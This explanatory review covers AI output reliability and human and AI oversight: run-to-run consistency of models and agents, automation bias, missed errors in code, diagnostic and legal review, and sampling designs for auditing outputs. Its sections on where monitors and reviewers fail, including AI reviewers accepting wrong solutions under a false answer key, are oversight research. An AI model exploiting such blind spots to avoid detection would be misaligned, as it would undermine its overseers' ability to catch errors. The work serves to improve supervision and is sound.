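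Leading models now vary little in their answers when asked the same short, clear question repeatedly. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 questions with an obvious or high-stakes answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They sampled 20 answers to each question from each model and had another model sort them into incompatible positions. The models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

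Further training on narrow data can undo this consistency. After training on examples of insecure code, GPT-4.1 took the equivalent of about 2.4 different positions per question on average. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in another set of specially trained models. Those models were deliberately odd, but a company that adapts a model to its own work would be wise to test the adapted version for consistency as well as accuracy.

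### What changed in two years of AI agents

Agents that use tools over many steps have more opportunities to vary. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent made five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 tasks, which involve searching the web and working with files, and at each of 26 τ-bench tasks, which involve handling airline customers' requests. The researchers excluded τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

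They measured outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four or one, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three or two. Two agents that each succeed 60% of the time can therefore score very differently. One that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 1, and one that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task scores 0.04.

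After each task, the agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used these ratings to measure calibration (whether tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time) and discrimination (whether successes get higher ratings than failures).

| Measure | Change over the 24 months |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rose steadily on both tests |
| Outcome consistency | Stayed low, with no dependable improvement across both tests |
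| Calibration | Improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models |
| Discrimination | Improved on τ-bench; flat on GAIA, and worse for some of the newest models |
| Stability when users reword a request | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Stability when tools fail or change format | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Keeping to rules on τ-bench | Fewer violations in recent models |

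Calibration mainly helps a supervisor estimate how often a model is wrong, while discrimination helps identify which answers are wrong. On GAIA, newer models became better at estimating how often they would succeed but not at telling which tasks they had failed. The improvement on τ-bench started from a very low level. For most models, keeping only the answers with the highest confidence gave no better results than keeping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. These figures come from just 26 tasks, so a few unusual failures could change them considerably.

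The low consistency scores also need careful interpretation, because an agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0 on this measure, even though it has become more useful. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more in their approach.

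The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their usual randomness. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so this randomness may have hidden some improvement in consistency. Reasoning models were more reliable on average than the others, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench or more predictable on GAIA.

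METR's data suggest that many of an agent's failures would recur if it tried the same task again. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) that in 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent. Agents therefore have consistent strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks, and a firm that repeats the same work can find many of them by testing the agent on that work first.

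Agents' horizons are still shorter when they must succeed every time. Zhao reports an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) that measured the length of task for which agents succeeded in all four of four runs half the time. This length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than their ordinary horizon, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would have one of about 50 minutes by the stricter standard.

Repeated runs are also relevant to whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on, which matters to a supervisor deciding when to check on it. Zhao shows that METR's curves can't support several analysts' conclusion that the risk falls, because the curves mix tasks of different difficulty. If half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure in each hour and the other half a 50% chance, agents will complete 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The risk appears to fall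 from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, though it is constant within every task.

If an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, it is as likely to succeed at the task twice in two attempts as to succeed once at a task twice as long. Zhao estimates from METR's original data that five leading models were more likely to succeed twice than to succeed once at double the length. Either the risk rises as a task goes on, or the time humans take is an imprecise measure of difficulty and agents nearly always solve some tasks of a given length and nearly always fail others. The estimate assumes that runs in different batches are independent, and in METR's newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to distinguish between the explanations.

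The evidence doesn't show that scale makes models more erratic overall. Larger models vary less from run to run on multiple-choice questions, and agents have shown no clear trend in two years. There is more reason to worry about long runs, where errors are more scattered, and about the errors that remain as models improve, because more of these are occasional lapses on questions the model usually gets right. A user who has seen the model answer such a question correctly has no particular reason to check its answer the next time.

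## Whether reviewers notice errors in the outputs they check

Checking an output prevents a mistake only if the reviewer recognises the error. Reviewer sensitivity is the probability that a reviewer who looks at a wrong output recognises it as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the reviewer rejects a correct output. Both matter, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have perfect sensitivity but would also reject every correct output.

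In a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of the system's ratings and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, noticing 29% of those that put a rating off by two points and 55% of those that put it off by four.

At those rates, an expert who reviews 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, will catch 44 errors, miss 56 and reject 90 correct outputs. If only 10 are wrong, the expert will catch about 4 and reject 99 correct ones. The share of rejections that are justified falls from about a third to about 4%, although the expert is as good at reviewing as before. The expert may soon learn to ignore their own suspicions.

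Sensitivity also depends on whether the reviewer can test an answer without already knowing it. Reviewers can do this with anagrams, as the supervision study by Zhou and colleagues showed, but to check a geographical or medical claim they usually have to know the subject or look the answer up. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. Omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there, according to *For the record* (2026), a review of software that drafts clinical notes.

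### Trusting the machine over the gauges

People also miss errors when the evidence is on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or its failure to make one, without checking other available information. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch gauges and a map, and press a button when certain events occurred. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

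The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations. On average, they estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below its actual 94%.

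The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. GPT-4 had a similarly mixed effect on the BCG consultants.

Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The product was imaginary and was wrong unusually often, so these figures aren't estimates of error rates in a clinic, but they show how strongly a suggestion can influence someone who is able to do the task.

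### Missing errors because they are rare

Reviewers are also more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have mostly studied it in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

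In 1,000 trials, those rates mean 35 misses among 500 targets (7%) and 3 misses among 10 targets (30%). Although the total number of misses is lower when targets are rare, each target is more than four times as likely to be missed. A supervisor who measured the 7% miss rate and assumed it still held would expect less than one miss among the 10 targets.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff. The targets they look for are much rarer than those in most experiments. In North American breast screening, for example, there are three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016).

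Researchers have offered more than one explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift in criterion, meaning that people demand more evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to wandering attention. The difference matters to a supervisor because the remedies have different side effects. A reviewer who has become too reluctant to object can catch more errors by objecting more readily, but will also raise more false alarms. Paying closer attention may catch more errors without that increase.

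The size of the effect could be different when people read a contract or a computer program instead of searching a picture. Still, both explanations would apply to someone who has just read 200 correct answers from a chatbot. If the effect does occur in this kind of review, making a model more accurate will reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers, but by a smaller proportion than it reduces the total number of errors.

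### Reviewing code, diagnoses and legal answers

Experiments with language models confirm that reviewers miss many errors, even when they know the model may be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a defect, such as mishandling an unusual case. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functionality.

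Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so how well a reviewer catches defects in one programming task is a poor predictor of how well they will catch them in the next.

Participants' confidence did not reliably show whether they had dealt with the defect. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

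*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 62%.

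In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants recorded their own guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Each person answered four questions, chosen so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three.

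Participants improved from 55% to 71% correct but would have scored 75% by simply accepting the model's answers. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's was wrong. But their overall score implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers, so they lost more than they gained. In general, when rejecting one answer means choosing the other, review beats plain acceptance only if

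e·s > (1 − e)·f

where e is the model's error rate, s the reviewer's sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. Here s was about 0.38 and f about 0.18. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time, a reviewer with the same sensitivity would have to reject fewer than 0.8% of its right answers to do any good. (A reviewer who investigates before overruling the model loses only time on a false alarm.)

All these experiments contained far more errors than a good current model would make on such short tasks. The physicians saw errors in half of their cases, and the coding agent got four tasks out of six wrong. If the low-prevalence effect applies to this kind of work, the same people would catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary use. But they might try harder when a real patient or product is at stake.

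### Whether explanations and displayed reasoning help

Explanations give reviewers more to check, but they can also persuade reviewers to agree. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. Some participants got structured guidance from the model on how to check its claims, but did no better overall.

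Showing people the case for both answers is more promising. Half of the participants in the first study read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before they talked to it. When the model was wrong, they were right more often than the other participants. Overall, though, they scored 73% against the others' 69%, a difference that chance could explain, and their stated probabilities were less accurate. The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical in general, which helps only when the model is wrong.

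Showing the steps of a model's work may have a similar effect on AI reviewers. In *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (2026), language models reviewed work that contained planted errors. They caught at least 99% of the errors on average whether the record of the steps was short or long, but longer records made them more likely to reject the work. The test was easy because the reviewers were always shown the evidence of each error, and the results don't directly show how people would perform.

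### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Reviewers often check only the final answer because that is quicker than following the argument. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured what this check misses. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Physicists and other AI models helped identify the first false step, if any, in each solution.

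The final answer was wrong in 83 solutions. Another 24 solutions, 16% of those with a right answer, contained an error in the reasoning. Someone who checked only the final answers against a perfect answer key would catch all 83 wrong answers but miss the 24 solutions with faulty reasoning.

Most of the 24 errors did little harm. Some were in side remarks or in attempts that the model later corrected, and others were too small to change the result. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the model was asked which property of a violin changes when a mute is fitted to the bridge, and in which direction. It answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the relevant property was the resonance frequency. That also falls, because the mute adds mass, so the answer was right by luck. The faulty reasoning does no harm to a user who needs only the answer, but it could mislead one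 who applies it to another instrument.

Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to flag solutions that contained errors, with and without access to the correct answer. When a solution's final answer was wrong, giving the models the correct answer raised the share they flagged by 30 percentage points. When the final answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, the share fell by 8 points, with a 95% interval from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. The models caught the additional errors by comparing answers, and there is no sign that they became better at checking the reasoning.

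Seven of the models reviewed wrong solutions alongside an answer key that falsely confirmed the wrong answer, and they flagged 39 percentage points fewer than when they had no key. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had previously identified the exact step where the reasoning failed, it accepted the solution when given the false key. When the key contradicted a sound solution, the models often objected to a correct step.

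Human reviewers might be less suggestible, but they also find reasoning hard to check. The physicists and the separate AI review agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both identified a faulty step, they chose the same one about half the time. Answer keys can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues found that the published answer was wrong or physically unsound for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely.

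### What has raised detection

General warnings seem to do little. Skitka's students, the programmers and Recchia and colleagues' participants all knew that the machine could be wrong. In Skitka's follow-up with 144 students, they resisted 36% of wrong recommendations under the usual instructions, 45% when ordered to verify every recommendation, and 57% when given an explanation of automation bias and how to avoid it. Only the explanation made a statistically reliable difference, and it didn't help students notice events that the aid had failed to announce. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation had no effect.

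Feedback on one's own mistakes may work better. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. The effect of a single failure seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

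People miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare, which is a reason to plant test errors among the outputs that reviewers check. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for this low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down. Detection increased only when they inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers got feedback, but false alarms increased too. A supervisor who knows where the planted errors are can also measure how many the reviewers catch.

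Reviewers who first work independently have something to compare with the machine's answer. This did not protect the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study, who recorded a guess beforehand but mostly knew too little to defend it. The experts in *EduPanel* had their own ratings and changed only 21% of them when the AI's rating contained a planted error, but they changed almost as many, 17%, when the AI's rating was right. The AI reviewers in the physics experiment located the exact error 42% of the time when they judged a solution before seeing the answer key, compared with 38% when they had the key from the start.

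Human review can be very effective when the reviewer has independent knowledge of the facts. *For the record* cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said, but someone reviewing a chatbot's legal research usually lacks comparable knowledge of the facts.

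A second reviewer should help if the two miss different errors. If each catches 70% of errors and their misses are independent, together they will catch 91%. The results are mixed. A second crew member made no difference in Skitka's experiment, and neither did a second searcher in the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) lists double reading by pairs among the remedies that have reduced misses. Whether a second reviewer helps may depend on the kind of error. *Errors in visual search* (2024) found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a good chance of finding them. They miss faint targets more consistently, so a second reader with the same weaknesses is likely to miss many of the same ones.

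## Choosing which outputs to check: the hard-looking ones or a random sample

A supervisor who can check only some outputs can pick the ones that look hard or take a random sample. The hard-looking outputs are a natural choice, because people would expect to get those wrong themselves. A random sample can seem wasteful, since most of the checks go to outputs that look fine. Which method works better depends partly on whether the supervisor wants to find and fix errors or to estimate how many are in the unchecked outputs.

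### Finding errors

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 200 of them look hard, and the supervisor has time to check 100. Targeted sampling uses all 100 checks on hard-looking outputs. Uniform sampling gives every output a 10% chance of being checked, so on average it covers 20 hard-looking outputs and 80 easy-looking ones. The table compares the two methods for a "steep" system, whose error rate rises steeply with apparent difficulty, and a "flat" system, whose error rate hardly rises.

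| | Steep system | Flat system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on hard-looking outputs | 20% | 5% |
| Error rate on easy-looking outputs | 1% | 4% |
| Errors among the 200 hard-looking outputs | 40 | 10 |
| Errors among the 800 easy-looking outputs | 8 | 32 |
| Errors found by 100 targeted checks | 20 | 5 |
| Errors found by 100 random checks | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Targeting finds about four times as many errors as random choice with the steep system, but less than one extra error with the flat system. Of the flat system's 42 errors, 32 are in easy-looking outputs, which a targeted check never covers. A supervisor with time to check all 200 hard-looking outputs would find 40 of the steep system's 48 errors but only 10 of the flat system's 42.

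Hard-looking outputs are riskier in both systems, but a supervisor who knows this can still gain almost nothing from checking those outputs instead of a random sample. The gain from such targeting varies among real systems. On METR's software tasks, agents succeed considerably less often when the tasks take people longer, which favours targeting. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, agents also struggled with many tasks that people find easy, so targeting would help much less there.

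These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error, and errors in hard-looking outputs are often harder to recognise. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the errors on hard-looking outputs and 90% of those on easy-looking ones. Targeting then catches 2.5 of the flat system's errors and random choice about 3.4, so random choice is better. In general, if e is the error rate in a group and s is the reviewer's sensitivity there, targeting catches more errors than random choice only if

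e(hard) × s(hard) > e(easy) × s(easy)

For the flat system, each check catches an average of 0.025 errors on hard-looking outputs and 0.036 on easy-looking ones. Someone who only wanted to catch as many errors as possible would do best to use all 100 checks on easy-looking outputs, catching 3.6 errors on average. For the steep system, the averages are 0.10 and 0.009, so checking hard-looking outputs catches far more errors, even with a reviewer who misses half of the hard errors.

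### Estimating how many errors remain

A supervisor who checks only the hard-looking outputs learns nothing about the error rate on the easy-looking ones. If the supervisor finds 5 errors in 100 hard-looking outputs, the error rate on the easy-looking ones could still be 0%, 4% or 10%.

People can overestimate or underestimate errors from such a sample. If they apply the 20% error rate from the steep system's sample to all 1,000 outputs, they will expect 200 errors when there are 48. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) warns that measuring a model on the cases where it is least certain will probably overestimate its errors, because those cases tend to be harder than average. If people instead assume that the easy-looking outputs are correct, they will miss 32 errors in the flat system.

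A random sample gives an estimate of the number of errors in the whole set, though often a rough one. If 5 of 100 randomly chosen outputs are wrong, the best estimate is 50 errors in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 113.

If n random checks find no errors, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. This is because the chance that all n checks find correct outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true error rate, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 100 checks the limit is 3%, which still allows 30 errors in 1,000 outputs. A limit of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 checks, more than there are outputs in this example, so a supervisor who needs a rate that low would have to check nearly everything.

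The rule of three applies only to errors that the reviewer would recognise. If the reviewer catches a share s of errors and finds none in n checks, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(n × s). For a reviewer who catches half of errors and finds none in 100 checks, the limit is 6%.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a review that used both kinds of sample. People checked a language model's decisions about data from clinical-trial protocols. They agreed with 35 of the 40 decisions in which the model had the least confidence, and with all 24 of another set chosen at random. From these rates, the paper estimates that the method is about as accurate as having two people do all the work independently. But 24 checks without a disagreement show only that the disagreement rate is below about 12%, roughly the rate among the low-confidence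 decisions, so the random sample was too small to show that the other decisions were any better.

### Dividing the checks between groups

A supervisor can often get a better estimate by sampling the hard-looking and easy-looking outputs separately and combining the results. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of checks between such groups so that the estimate varies as little as possible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, give the rule as

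m ∝ N × σ

where m is the number of checks in a group, N is the number of outputs in it, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. When outputs are simply right or wrong and a share p are wrong, σ is √(p(1 − p)). This is largest when p is 50%, because the outcome of each check is then hardest to guess.

For the steep system, N × σ is 200 × 0.40 = 80 for the hard-looking outputs and 800 × 0.0995 ≈ 80 for the easy-looking ones, so each group should get 50 checks. A hard-looking output is 20 times as likely to be wrong as an easy-looking one but should be only four times as likely to be checked. This split lowers the standard error of the estimated total number of errors from about 20 with uniform sampling to about 15.

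For the flat system, the rule assigns about 22 checks to the hard-looking outputs and 78 to the easy-looking ones, close to the average of 20 and 80 under uniform sampling. The standard error is about 19 errors with both methods. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for evaluations that combine a cheap, inaccurate rater with an expensive, accurate one. If the cheap rater's expected error is the same for every input, the best rule is to choose inputs for the expensive rater at random. Targeting therefore helps with estimation, as with finding errors, only if the supervisor can tell where errors are more likely.

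When outputs have different chances of a check, the supervisor can't simply count the errors found. Each one has to count as 1/π errors, where π is the probability that its output would get a check. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. With 50 checks in each group, a hard-looking output has a 25% chance of a check, so each error found there counts as 4. An easy-looking output has a 6.25% chance, so each error there counts as 16. For the steep system, the supervisor will find an average of 10 hard errors and half an easy one:

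10 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 48

which is the true total. The method is right on average because an error with probability π of getting a check adds 1/π to the estimate with that probability, and so adds 1 on average. It doesn't matter whether the supervisor's ideas about difficulty are correct. What matters is that every output has some chance of a check, and that the supervisor knows what that chance is. If the easy-looking outputs have no chance at all, no weight can account for their errors.

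An estimate that is right on average can still be far off on any one occasion. In this example, the supervisor will usually find either no errors or one among the easy-looking outputs, and finding one raises the estimate by 16 errors. If the reviewer rejects a correct easy-looking output, the estimate also rises by 16.

### When errors cluster or the model changes

The 3/n rule depends on choosing the outputs independently. Suppose the 1,000 outputs come from 50 documents, 20 from each, and the system gets all 20 outputs from one document wrong because it misread a bad scan. A supervisor who checks 100 outputs chosen at random from the whole set has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of these errors. A supervisor who picks five documents at random and checks all 100 of their outputs has only a 10% chance. The second supervisor has in effect drawn a sample of five, which is far too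 small to put a useful limit on the error rate. Checking one day's work, or one user's, has the same weakness if errors tend to occur together.

Clusters can also make errors easier to fix. A supervisor who finds one wrong output from the scanned document can read its neighbours and find the other 19. The supervisor should leave those extra checks out of the estimate, because they were chosen after an error was found.

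A sample's results also apply only to the version of the system that was sampled. Suppose an update turns the steep system into the flat one. Total errors fall by an eighth, from 48 to 42, but errors on easy-looking outputs quadruple. A supervisor who checks only hard-looking outputs will see errors fall from 20 to 5 per 100 checks and may conclude that three quarters of all errors have gone. The supervisor might reasonably respond by checking less, even though most of the remaining errors are in the easy-looking outputs, which nobody checks.

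Random checks would reveal this change, though not necessarily at once. If the supervisor checks 40 easy-looking outputs in every batch of 1,000, they will find an average of 1.6 errors per batch after the update, but there is about a 20% chance of finding none in the first batch. The chance of finding none in the first three is below 1%. The supervisor shouldn't combine these results with checks from before the update, because the combined error rate would be wrong for both versions.

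### Combining targeted and random checks

Tax authorities face a similar problem, because they want both to recover unpaid tax and to know how much is unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs separate audits for these purposes. Each year the IRS audits about 15,000 returns selected at random within groups such as income classes. It uses these audits to estimate the total tax that people fail to report, and to train a score that predicts which returns need correcting. It then uses the score to select returns for its targeted audits. The random audits therefore keep the targeted ones up to date, but they also burden many people who have paid what they owe.

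Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the true result for every return, and simulated choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. In the table, bias is how far the average estimate of mean underreporting was from the truth, and spread is how much the estimates varied between repetitions of the simulation.

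| How the simulation chose returns | Unreported tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Higher chances for higher predicted amounts, with weighting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

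Adding a random share to targeted audits reduced the tax found by little, if at all. The three designs that used predictions found similar amounts, with overlapping confidence intervals. Henderson and colleagues report that even a 10% random share cut the bias by a factor of more than 2.5. Weighting removed nearly all the bias but made each estimate much less stable. With bias and spread combined, the slightly biased estimate in the second row was typically off by about 10%, and the nearly unbiased one in the third row by about 31%. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. A company that only wants a rough idea of a system's error rate may reasonably prefer the more stable estimate.

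A supervisor of an AI system can combine the two kinds of check in one rule. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use

π(x) = (1 − τ) × π_target(x) + τ × π_uniform(x)

where π_target is the probability of checking output x under a targeted rule, π_uniform is the same for every output, and τ is the random share. Suppose the supervisor in the example sets τ to one half. Hard-looking outputs then have a 30% chance of a check and easy-looking ones 5%, for an average of 60 hard and 40 easy checks. They will find about 12.4 of the steep system's errors, compared with 20 by pure targeting and 4.8 by pure random choice. For the flat system they will find 4.6. In return for finding fewer errors in the steep system, they get an estimate that covers every output, and some warning if the errors move.

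The random share also limits the damage when the targeting score is wrong. If the score gives a wrong output almost no chance of being checked and the supervisor happens to check it, its very large weight will dominate the estimate. In the example, an error can count as at most 20 if half of the checks are random, and at most 100 if 10% are. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which examines the risks of using language models to label research data, includes a method with a 10% uniform share that otherwise samples texts in proportion to how likely the model is predicted to have labelled them wrongly. The method in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) chooses from a range of rules between uniform and targeted sampling, all with the same budget.

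### Making use of the outputs nobody checks

Zrnic and Candès also use predictions for the outputs that nobody checks. Let f(x) be the predicted probability that output x is wrong. Let y be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ξ be 1 if the supervisor checks it and 0 otherwise. The estimated error rate is the average over all outputs of

f(x) + (y − f(x)) × ξ/π(x)

The first term uses a prediction for every output, and the second uses the checked outputs to correct those predictions. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The best rule is to check each output with a probability proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error, √E[(y − f(x))² | x]. If f(x) is the error rate of the output's group, this square root equals σ and the rule is the same as Neyman's.

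On data from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, this method needed roughly 70% to 85% fewer labels than ordinary random sampling to reach the same precision. Much of that reduction came simply from using predictions. Choosing which cases to label needed about 20% to 60% fewer labels than random sampling that used the same predictions. When Zrnic and Candès trained the prediction model on only 10 survey responses, choosing cases this way could do worse than uniform random sampling. Retraining the model after every 100 new responses fixed this.

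Kossen and colleagues' active testing applies similar ideas to measuring a model's average error. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts where the first is likely to be wrong. The tester then picks cases at random, with probabilities proportional to the predicted error, and weights the results to remove the bias this selection introduces. They generally advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate, because it would predict low error on the cases where it is confidently wrong. A different type of model, or a combination of several models, tends to be more useful.

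### Measured savings on language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models, with moderate gains. On tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, active testing typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% for the same number of labels. A small surrogate could guide the testing of a model ten times its size. The method did badly in one case, which the researchers traced to many wrong labels in the data. This probably happened because a wrong label on an easy sentence looks like an unexpected error and gets a large weight, as a reviewer's false alarm would.

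Liu and colleagues found that two versions of this weighting method were no better than uniform sampling when models had to write out their answers. They attribute this to the weights, which become very large where the surrogate is confident and the tested model is not. Instead, they had a smaller model answer each question ten times, sorted the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varied, and used an approximation of Neyman's rule to divide the checks among the groups. This saved 15% to 28% of the labels on four tests. For GPT-5.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 chosen by uniform sampling.

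Dividing the checks better among the groups may not improve the estimate much further. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, their method reduced the average squared error of the estimate to 83.7% of its value under uniform sampling. An ideal division, which would require knowing all the answers in advance, reduced it to 82.8%. Better groups could help more, but that would require finding features that separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

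As in the survey data, much of the saving can come from the predictions rather than from the choice of outputs to check. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's, using a larger model's preferences in place of people's. Their targeted method reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget, but it was only slightly better than random checks that used the same cheap ratings. Its advantage was larger when they kept only the comparisons that were easiest and hardest for the cheap rater.

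*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to judge cases and human labels to correct those judgements. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach the same precision as the best competing method did with about 1,100. In a simulation with uniform auditing, its way of combining the labels with the models' judgements needed 36% fewer labels than a standard method. Learning which cases to audit needed about 10% fewer labels than uniform auditing.

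In that simulation, the results depended heavily on the score used to choose which cases to audit. Auditing the cases on which the judges were undecided was about as good as uniform auditing, and auditing those on which they disagreed was markedly worse. The value of auditing a case depended on how unpredictable the human label was given everything known about the case, and the judges' doubts were a poor guide to that. Anyone who targets outputs that several models disagree about should therefore test whether this beats a random sample.

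Gao and colleagues' method also lets a supervisor check the results repeatedly and stop once the estimate is precise enough. Under such a rule, an ordinary 95% interval may contain the true value less than 95% of the time, because each look is another chance to stop when the estimate is misleading.

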